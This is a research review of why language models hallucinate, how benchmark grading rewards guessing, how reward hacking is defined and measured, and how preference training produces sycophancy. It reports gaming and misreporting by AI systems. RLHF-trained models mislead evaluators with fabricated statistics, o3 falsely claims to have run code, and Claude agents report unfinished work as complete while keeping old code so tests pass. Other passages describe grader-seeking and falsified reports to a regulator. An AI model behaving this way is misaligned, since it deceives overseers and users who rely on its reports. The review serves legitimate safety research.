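The bound is very close to the actual error rate in the example of the chemist's birthday. A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore labels every date invalid, which is correct for the errors and wrong for the true date, so its classification error rate is one half. The bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

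Next-word training tends to keep δ small, because if a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions. Training would normally make that change.

The 2025 and 2026 papers also extend the once-seen result to prompted models that can say "I don't know". With a hundred million training examples, 364 wrong answers per question and perfect calibration, a once-seen share of 20% implies an error rate of at least about 18%. With a million examples, that minimum drops to about 8% because the correction for sampling error is larger. Adding "I don't know" answers to the training text doesn't remove the bound, because the bound depends on the questions that received a real answer exactly once. The bound doesn't apply to facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, and models rarely get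 those wrong.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appeared in training. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the once-seen share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which reduced false statements by up to 40%. The reduction was significant in six of the eight configurations. The direction of these effects supports the theory, but their size varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns advise against using the bound to calculate a precise rate.

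### Assumptions and objections

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, set out the strong assumptions behind the original proof. It counts a statement as true if the source of the training text could have produced it, and it treats every statement absent from the training data as equally likely to be true. Real models can often tell which unseen statements are more likely. For example, they can infer a person's likely nationality from other details even if no document states it. The proof therefore applies much better to facts like someone's birthday or what they ate for lunch than to facts the model can infer from what it has learned.

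Das and Srivastava show that making a model less calibrated does not by itself prevent false statements. In their analysis, a model that gives probability to statements outside its training data will produce falsehoods with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not solve the problem either. Within their framework, which has no prompts or refusals, a model can avoid falsehoods only by repeating what it has seen.

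The theory doesn't explain invented references well, though they are the best-known fabrications. Publications usually appear in several places, such as author pages, indexes and other papers' bibliographies, so few of them should be facts that appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala concluded that invented references are not statistically necessary. Kalai and colleagues suggest a different and plausible explanation, that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would. The migraine request raises a further problem because the study it asks about doesn't exist. Kalai and Vempala mention a similar prompt, which asks for the names of the "15 Elves of San Salami". It has no factual completion, and a model that has rarely seen such prompts answered with a correction may supply names.

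*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that models guess. It argues that a language model always produces a next token and has no mechanism for withholding one, so incentives can change the style of a fabrication but cannot remove the need for it. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a fixed database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also rejects the claim that fabrication is inevitable. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the biomedical reference requests described earlier, which shows that training can make declining common. Still, a model will decline only if something in training has made that response likely.

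### Why guessing pays

Later training could teach models to decline when they lack information, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. If a correct answer scores 1 while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing beats declining whenever p is above 0. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that the incentive is especially clear in multiple-choice tests. With four options, random guessing scores an average of 0.25 points per question. Randomly guessing a birthday scores an average of only 1/365 of a point, which is still more than declining would score.

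A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and declining scores 0, the expected score of a guess is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. At 80% the guess is worth 0.2, and at exactly 75% it makes no difference. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.)

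Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades responses from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for one that is fair but contains factual errors or hallucinations, so an invented answer may score higher than an honest refusal to answer.

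Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show that grading on accuracy alone rewards guessing. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt told the same models that only correct answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

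These benchmarks usually grade finished models, so their scores are not training rewards. Kalai and colleagues argue that the scores influence training indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and models that score well. The link is more direct when developers train models on automatically checked tasks, where the reward is often a right-or-wrong grade.

### Error rates in recent models

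In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system declined to answer. The percentages of wrong and declined answers below are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

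| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard reduced errors for every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. Wrong answers are only a rough measure of fabrication, because some repeat errors from the training data.

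The safeguard works much like semantic entropy with two samples. It removed a third of the errors from Claude Opus 4.5, the model that already declined most often, and about two-thirds of the errors from the other models. This may be because a model that declines when its answers would vary is left mainly with consistent errors. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern. After they allowed the models to express uncertainty, detectors based on uncertainty missed 50.4% of the confident errors that persisted under every variant, up from 34.2%.

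Kalai and colleagues also told the models how much credit they would receive for declining to answer. The models declined more often as the credit rose, but not often enough. When the scoring was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models would have scored better by declining every question.

For slightly newer models, the website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates on a factual test called AA-Omniscience: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates cover only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. On 86% of those questions, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Calculated the same way, the SimpleQA rates are about 97% for Gemini 3 Pro, 92% for Grok 4, 86% for GPT-5 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. The AA-Omniscience figures deserve less weight because they are second-hand, but both tests show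 that models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining.

### What preference training adds

OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the post-trained model's did so less well. Kalai and Vempala present calibration as something a model gives up to produce fewer falsehoods, since their theorem implies that a calibrated model must produce some. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the later research, Vempala (2025) instead describes the lost calibration as damage done by training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

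Both can be right, because a model can lose calibration in different ways. If training moves probability from doubtful answers to "I don't know", the model no longer matches its training text but fabricates less. It becomes overconfident, and fabricates as much as before, if training instead concentrates probability from several doubtful answers on one of them. A single calibration score does not distinguish these cases, and the GPT-4 test could not measure how often the model declines to answer, because the only possible answers were A, B, C and D. A more useful standard is behavioural calibration, Kalai and colleagues' term for answering only when the chance of being right exceeds a stated threshold.

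Preference training can reduce false output. It did so for InstructGPT on tasks with a supplied text, and Kalai and colleagues cite several reports that post-training makes models repeat fewer misconceptions and conspiracy theories. These errors are easier to target than errors about obscure facts, because a grader can check a summary against its source and will often recognise a popular myth, but may not know when a little-known chemist was born.

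When graders can't check an answer, the incentive to guess may be stronger than under right-or-wrong grading. A penalty for errors discourages fabrication only to the extent that the grader can detect them. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to any answer that looks correct, subtracts 3 points for an error it notices, and gives 0 for declining. If it noticed every error, an answer with a 10% chance of being right would be worth −2.6 points on average. If it notices only one error in five, the same answer is worth 0.1 + 0.72 − 0.54 = 0.28 points, so guessing scores higher than declining.

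An answer's wording may also affect its reward. Leng and colleagues (2024) reported that reward models gave higher scores to responses that expressed high confidence, regardless of their quality. Training against such a reward model would make an assistant sound more confident without making it better informed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also says that reward models encourage guessing, but supports the point mainly with benchmark grading rules.

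The *TruthRL* experiment, which changed the reward for declining to answer, is still the most direct evidence that a reward can increase fabrication. *I-CALM* (2026) and the SimpleQA experiments with stated penalties change only the prompt, so they show how a trained model responds to incentives but not how training produced its behavior.

Other stages of training can teach a model to answer without a basis. If demonstrations include facts that the base model never learned, the model may learn to state facts it doesn't have. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the rate of false statements and later raised it. This could help explain why Naboulsi found that most of the rise in invented citations came at the demonstration stage. Naboulsi notes that Kalai and colleagues name missing knowledge and the incentive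 to guess as causes but do not separate them experimentally. Naboulsi therefore compares questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. The model knows about equally little in both cases, but a refusal is the ideal response only when the question has no answer.

Before preference training begins, a model thus already has gaps in its knowledge, falsehoods it has absorbed, and the ability to produce a plausible date or reference for almost any prompt. Preference training could make the model more likely to guess when it should decline, and could make its wording more confident and its guesses more consistent. GPT-5-mini's error rate rose by 56 percentage points when its instructions told it to guess, so a tendency to guess can account for a large share of the false answers users see. No one has measured how much of this tendency comes from preference rewards rather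 than from demonstrations or right-or-wrong grading.

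## What counts as reward hacking

A program trained to score points in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Researchers agree that this is reward hacking, but they disagree about how much worse the real outcome must be for a behavior to count, and what it should be compared with. Flattery and invented references count as reward hacking under some definitions but not others.

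### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions. An assistant's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible responses. If J is the average reward a policy earns, a proxy is hackable when there are two policies, π and π′, such that

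J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but the proxy rewards only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
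| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |

Switching to the attic raises the proxy reward and halves the true one. If the proxy also rewarded the bedroom, no change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one, even though the kitchen would still earn nothing. An incomplete proxy is therefore not always hackable.

A proxy reward for a language model is almost always hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system can adjust its action probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. A proxy can therefore rank every individual response correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3, so that the proxy overrates the middle answer. A model that gives the best and worst answers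 equally often averages 1.5 on both rewards. If it switches to always giving the middle answer, its proxy reward rises to 2 and its true reward falls to 1.

A hackable proxy may never be hacked, because training may never reach the harmful policy. The definition also counts mismatches that hardly matter in practice. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would not reward solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to learn how to do so. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict.

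Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead compare the trained policy with a base policy, which for a self-driving car could be typical human driving. They define reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse's. Under Laidlaw's definition, a model that improves during training and then loses half of the improvement has not hacked its reward.

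### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a model is optimised harder against a proxy reward. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

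Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. The gold reward, measured from the starting model's average, followed

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α describes the early gain and β how quickly the gain erodes. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/2β and has a height of α²/4β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and returns to its starting level when d is 5. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

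Larger proxy reward models and more preference data generally produced higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The usual KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold reward reached at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

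Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, the expected share of a proxy gain that is real is

Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)]

If true quality and noise have equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy score is a real gain in quality. Quality then rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. It can fall only if the noise has a different distribution or the proxy has a systematic error, such as overvaluing a feature that makes answers worse.

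Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on pairs of compared responses, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. Correcting for response length did not remove overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward they reached grew roughly with √log M. If the growth were exactly proportional, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the peak by only about 40%. A curve based on log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.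 Their theory also implies that developers with more preference data can safely let a model move further from its starting point.

These experiments all use an AI model's judgement as the ground truth. If this gold model gave flattery higher scores, more flattery would appear on the curve as an improvement. The curves show that over-optimisation happens, but not how much of it is sycophancy or fabrication.

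### A process, a behaviour and a motive

Gao and colleagues use the central idea of reward hacking to describe a process in training. Others apply the term to a behaviour in a finished model. The standard example is a coding agent that gets a program past its tests without solving the problem. Calling this a hack usually assumes that training rewarded something similar.

The term "reward hacking" can also suggest that the model is trying to obtain reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and distinguish it from reward hacking. A model can learn a narrow habit of getting around difficult tests without representing a grader, while a reward-seeking model may behave well because it expects good behaviour to be rewarded. In one of their examples, a model was asked for a random odd number but also saw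 stray data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. After reasoning about the grader, it answered 4.

To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents reported that graders reward one style of Python code while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is

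grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the grader rejects it

If a model used a style 80% of the time when it believed graders liked it and 30% when it believed they didn't, the gap would be 50 percentage points. Because the other authority always wants the opposite, a large gap is hard to explain as an attempt to please everyone.

The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued in checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. As expected, the gap was larger in a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to hack rewards. It was 86 points for one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The unmodified model's gap shows that a model can be somewhat sensitive to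 graders without being deliberately trained to hack rewards.

### Neighbouring terms

Specification gaming usually means satisfying an objective as stated without achieving its purpose. It need not involve a learned reward or even a neural network. Skalse and colleagues mention an evolved electronic circuit that was supposed to oscillate but picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own oscillations.

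Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward, for example by altering a sensor or the memory where a score is stored. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. Some researchers separate it from reward gaming, in which the system scores well without interfering with the reward process, but the boundary is imprecise. A reward could in principle penalise tampering if the system's description of the world included the effects of tampering.

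Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward hacking because the agent does not exploit a fault in the reward. Højmark and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was at the right-hand end of each level during training. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. During training, this earned the reward and also did what the designers wanted. It fails only when the coin is somewhere else.

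### Four levels of reward hacking

Wang and colleagues classify reward hacking by what the model exploits, which ranges from the surface features of a response to the system around the model.

| Level | What the model exploits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface qualities that correlate with high scores | Padding, sycophancy, inflated politeness, formatting |
| Representation | Shortcuts that a grader of final results can't distinguish from real work | Fabricated reasoning, memorised solution patterns |
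| Evaluator | Weaknesses of a particular reward model or judge | Concealed errors, responses tailored to a judge's biases |
| Environment | Tests, tools, logs and other channels the grader relies on | Altered tests, reward tampering |

They explain all four levels with the proxy compression hypothesis. Human objectives involve many qualities, such as truth, tone and safety. A grader compresses these into a single score, so responses of very different quality can receive the same score. Training for high scores then pushes the model towards responses for which the score is least informative. Over repeated rounds of training, models and graders adapt to each other and may end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

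Sycophancy and fabrication do not fit neatly into the table's categories. The scheme lists sycophancy under features, but Wang and colleagues assign a deeper form of it to the level of representation. In this form, a model builds an argument around the user's belief and leaves out the evidence against it. Fabricated reasoning can also depend on surface qualities, if a grader rewards explanations for sounding confident.

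The hypothesis also needs an extra step to explain why fabrication would increase. Suppose a valid proof and an invented one lead to the same answer and receive the same score. In the idealised solution for preference training, equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor, so the invented proof becomes neither more nor less likely relative to the valid one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that fabrication takes less computation or is more reliable for the model than real reasoning. This is plausible where a shortcut produces the rewarded answer more often than real reasoning does. If a model can solve a problem properly 20% of the time but guess its answer 50% of the time, guessing earns more reward on average. Saving computation matters on its own only if the reward penalises computation or the model already tends to take the shorter route when training starts.

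The hypothesis is most useful when it identifies what a grader fails to distinguish, because developers can then change the grader and see whether the behaviour changes. It is weaker as a claim that reward hacking is inevitable. Wang and colleagues call over-optimisation a structural guarantee, but Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking, and Gao's curves suggest that optimisation can be stopped before the decline. Wang and colleagues also argue that models progress from simple shortcuts to more strategic misbehaviour, which requires evidence that one behaviour spreads to another.

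### How much the umbrella covers

On the broadest reading, any fault that training produces or fails to remove is reward hacking. The true objective includes everything the developers wanted, so every fault reveals some difference between that objective and the reward. This reading makes sycophancy and fabrication reward hacking almost by definition, but it also makes the label uninformative, because the label covers both faults that the reward encouraged and faults that it did not affect.

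Wang and colleagues' own definition is narrower, requiring that training shift probability towards outputs that raise the proxy reward and make the true outcome worse. Several cases from the earlier sections fail this test. A base model's guess at an obscure birthday is a fabrication, but no preference reward produced it. Naboulsi found that most of the rise in invented citations came before preference training began. A model may also have learned from ordinary text or demonstrations to agree with people. That agreement is reward hacking only if the reward made it more common and the developers wanted something else. Reassurance that users and developers both value is not a failure of the objective.

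A narrow definition still has to specify what the trained model is compared with. Suppose a base model has proxy and true rewards of 0. After training, its proxy reward is 3 and its true reward is 1, but it flatters its users. A version trained to be equally useful without the flattery would have a proxy reward of 2.5 and a true reward of 1.4. By the standard of Laidlaw and colleagues, the trained model has not hacked its reward, because its true reward is higher than the base model's. Compared with the version that doesn't flatter, however, it has gained 0.5 points of proxy reward and lost 0.4 points of true reward.

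The second comparison is more useful for explaining a particular behaviour. An assistant can improve overall while acquiring a bad habit, and that improvement doesn't show where the habit came from. To show that sycophancy or fabrication is a reward hack, researchers would need to find that the reward favoured it over a better response the model could have given, and that training on this reward made it more common. Preference training increases some agreement in this way, since reward models can learn to favour agreement from the judgements of human raters. Researchers have to classify each case separately, because a single assistant may produce two similar fabrications of which only one is a reward hack.

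### Persuading the grader

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest case of reward hacking through false text. It tested whether training makes a model's answers more correct or merely more convincing to human evaluators. The model did two tasks: choosing between two answers to a question about a long passage and arguing for its choice, and writing a program. Both tasks had known correct results, which the evaluators could not see.

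For the questions, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two different reward models. One was trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences submitted to the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so it based the reward only on whether a program passed two simple tests. This imitated how people had evaluated programs in a pilot study.

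For each setting, evaluators then judged 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after it. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and they earned more money for correct judgements. The outputs' correctness barely changed in any setting, but the evaluators' approval rose.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
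| Questions, specialised reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the specialised reward, evaluators made more mistakes than random guessing would produce. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because they used the full three minutes on questions from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting.

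Wen and colleagues found that the models invented evidence both before and after training, but did so more persuasively afterward. In one case, the original model gave a muddled argument that open-access publishing increases publishers' funds. The trained model supported the same wrong answer with fabricated statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also argued more consistently and selected passages that appeared to support its answer. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the checks that evaluators wrote.

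As a control, the team rewarded models for actual correctness instead. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. Changing the reward changed the outcome, which is much stronger evidence of reward hacking than finding persuasive falsehoods in a finished model.

Whether the result counts as reward hacking still depends on the definition used and on what the true objective is. If the objective is correctness alone, correctness did not clearly fall, so the model gained approval without serving the objective rather than by damaging it. If the objective includes leaving people able to judge an answer, performance on it did fall. The behaviour is not the usual form of sycophancy under either objective, because the evaluators had not told the model which answer they believed, so it had no stated opinion to follow.

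The experiment used small models and limited evaluators' time, and evaluators with more time might have been misled less often. However, similar time limits are realistic for much preference data. The same persuasive qualities that misled the evaluators could also mislead developers who check a few outputs by hand.

### False reports of work

An agent that carries out long tasks may falsely report that it ran a test, finished an assignment or checked a result. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 and found that it often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned these claims, o3 tended to defend them. Halstead and Westover report that o3-mini sometimes claimed to have completed tasks beyond its abilities.

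Later models report their work misleadingly in less obvious ways. In Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes long programming and research projects with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 regularly left large, loosely specified tasks unfinished and reported that they were complete. It listed everything it had done and omitted or played down the rest. When Greenblatt asked it to change how a body of code handled simultaneous tasks, it added new functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed. It then reported that it had kept the old code deliberately, for compatibility.

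False reports can mislead other AI systems as well. Greenblatt asked a model to combine several attempts at a task, one of which had achieved its high score by cheating. The model summarised the attempts without clearly flagging the cheating, but identified it immediately when asked. Reviewing models caught many problems, particularly when Greenblatt told them what kind of cheating to look for, but the original agent's write-up sometimes persuaded them that the work was sound.

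Greenblatt proposes that these models have a general tendency to seek apparent success, driven by a mixture of habits that earned reward in training. Greenblatt thinks the likely cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. The essay draws mainly on personal experience with unusually difficult projects, so it provides little evidence of how often false reports occur in ordinary use. It also predates the newest models. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problem would greatly diminish within a year on comparable tasks, but expected it to persist where even experts struggle to judge the work.

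Agents also invent details whose connection to reward is less obvious. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* recounts how four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or other false claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. Inflated claims about a project might make it look successful, but an invented address defeats the purpose of the email, so inventing addresses looks more like ordinary fabrication.

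### Hack, honest mistake or gap in self-knowledge

A false report can have several causes, and they call for different remedies. *Why did my model do that?* illustrates this with a coding agent that puts a bug in the software meant to monitor it. The agent might be scheming against its developers, or it might be confused. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's essay similarly asks how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it.

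The natural first check is the record of the agent's actions. Greenblatt describes an agent that ran a script to set up new machines, got errors, and reported only that the task was done. If the script had returned a false success message, the agent's report would have been an honest mistake. Here the agent had access to the errors, though it may have overlooked them.

A knowledge check can test whether an agent knew about a failure it left out of its report. Researchers could return to the point just before the report and ask the agent to list each step and whether it succeeded. If it lists the failure there but omits it from an ordinary summary, it had the information and didn't report it. Greenblatt's agents often admitted to unfinished work when asked directly, which suggests they knew about it. But a question such as "Did you complete everything?" can imply that something is missing,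 and a sycophantic model might agree for that reason. Researchers therefore also need to ask the same question after tasks that the agent did complete. If it admits to failures there too, its admissions are weak evidence of what it knew.

False claims that come from a gap in self-knowledge differ from reward hacking. Transluce noted that OpenAI's reasoning models did not keep their private reasoning from earlier turns in a conversation. When a user asked o3 how it had reached an answer, the model could not consult that reasoning and may have invented a plausible account. Researchers can test this explanation by restoring the missing reasoning and checking whether the false claims disappear, as they should if lack of access caused them. If the claims remain, that explanation becomes less likely.

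Reasoning traces can provide more direct evidence. Halstead and Westover argue that without them, it can be unclear whether hallucination, sycophancy or deliberate deception is to blame. They report that o3-mini's reasoning on difficult requests often revealed an intention to deceive. An explicit plan to mislead is strong evidence of deception, but its absence proves little, because the studies Wang and colleagues review found that written reasoning often omits what determined an answer.

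Even a knowingly false report is not necessarily a reward hack, because the model could be following an instruction to sound positive or imitating cheerful progress reports in its training text. The direction of the errors is one clue. Confusion should sometimes make a model underrate its work, but Greenblatt almost never saw a model volunteer that it might have done a poor job. Optimistic training text could also produce this bias, so decisive evidence has to come from changing the reward.

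OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a training method in which a model gives its main answer and then writes a confession, an account of what it did that is rewarded only for honesty. Admitting to a hack increases the reward for the confession and does not reduce the reward for the main answer. The method made misbehaviour considerably more visible in OpenAI's tests. A confession that admits what the main answer concealed shows that the model can produce an accurate account when its reward favours one. It doesn't prove that the model had already represented that information when it wrote the main answer, because confession training may also teach it to check its work more carefully.

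Researchers could test the main answer directly with the two-run experiment proposed for the invented migraine study, this time letting only one grader compare the agent's report with the record of its actions. To show that the agent sought the reward itself, they would need another experiment that changes only the agent's beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues ran such an experiment, in which a model faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Early in o3's reinforcement learning, the model's honesty depended little on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty or completing the task at any cost, but late in training it depended heavily on that belief.

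## How rewards learned from human preferences produce agreement

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that raters favour responses that agree with the user, a reward model learns to score such responses highly, and training then makes them more common. Researchers have tested each step, and have also found agreement with the user in models not yet trained on raters' preferences.

### What raters reward

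Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then fitted the model

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if response B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature in raters' choices, and σ converts the total into a probability. The model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

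With everything else equal, a single feature changed the chance that raters preferred a response by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone sometimes had more influence. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. Raters therefore rewarded both truth and agreement, but a response can't offer both when the user is wrong.

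The analysis did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, made this distinction for three datasets. An AI judge rated how strongly each response agreed with the user's claim. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed more than the rejected response, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

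| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The Meta team concludes that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF well, but the largest figure in the table comes from Chatbot Arena, where users preferred support for invalid moral claims. Raters also had different tasks in the three datasets. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people using the site, while Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

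If most users in a dataset are right, raters will often have good reason to prefer responses that agree with the user. A reward model trained on those preferences may learn to score agreement itself highly, even when the user is wrong.

### What reward models learn

Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then scored possible replies with the preference model used to train Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a brief correction 95% of the time. The brief corrections gave no explanation, so some of this result may reflect a preference for fuller answers. The sycophantic reply usually scored below a correction that also explained the user's mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time.

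Similarly, crowdworkers tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Without internet access, some of them probably could not tell which reply was true. A wish for flattery is a less likely explanation for their errors, because they were not playing the part of the mistaken user. The sycophantic replies were also unusually persuasive, because the team had selected each one from 4,096 samples.

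The bias varies greatly between reward models and subjects. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took cases where a reward model initially favoured the correct answer and measured how often it switched to a wrong answer that the user suggested. The rate ranged from 11.7% for Skywork-Llama-8B on one set of factual questions to 86.9% for a DeBERTa model on mathematics. AllenAI-Llama-8B switched in 26.5% of cases on the same factual questions and 75.6% on mathematics.

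### What happens when training raises the score

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether selecting or training for high scores increased sycophancy. They measured three forms: warmer feedback on work the user likes, answers that shift towards the user's opinion, and repetition of the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. For best-of-N selection, they drew up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 and kept the one that the Claude 2 preference model scored highest. As N grew, opinion-matching answers and repeated mistakes became less common. Both fell further when the team also gave the preference model a request for truthful responses.

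Reinforcement learning produced a different pattern. Biased feedback and repeated mistakes increased during Claude 2's training. In a second model, with 52 billion parameters, biased feedback and opinion-matching answers increased, but repeated mistakes showed no clear trend. Wang and colleagues write that sycophantic tendencies increase significantly during reinforcement learning from human feedback, but this is too general, because only biased feedback rose in both runs.

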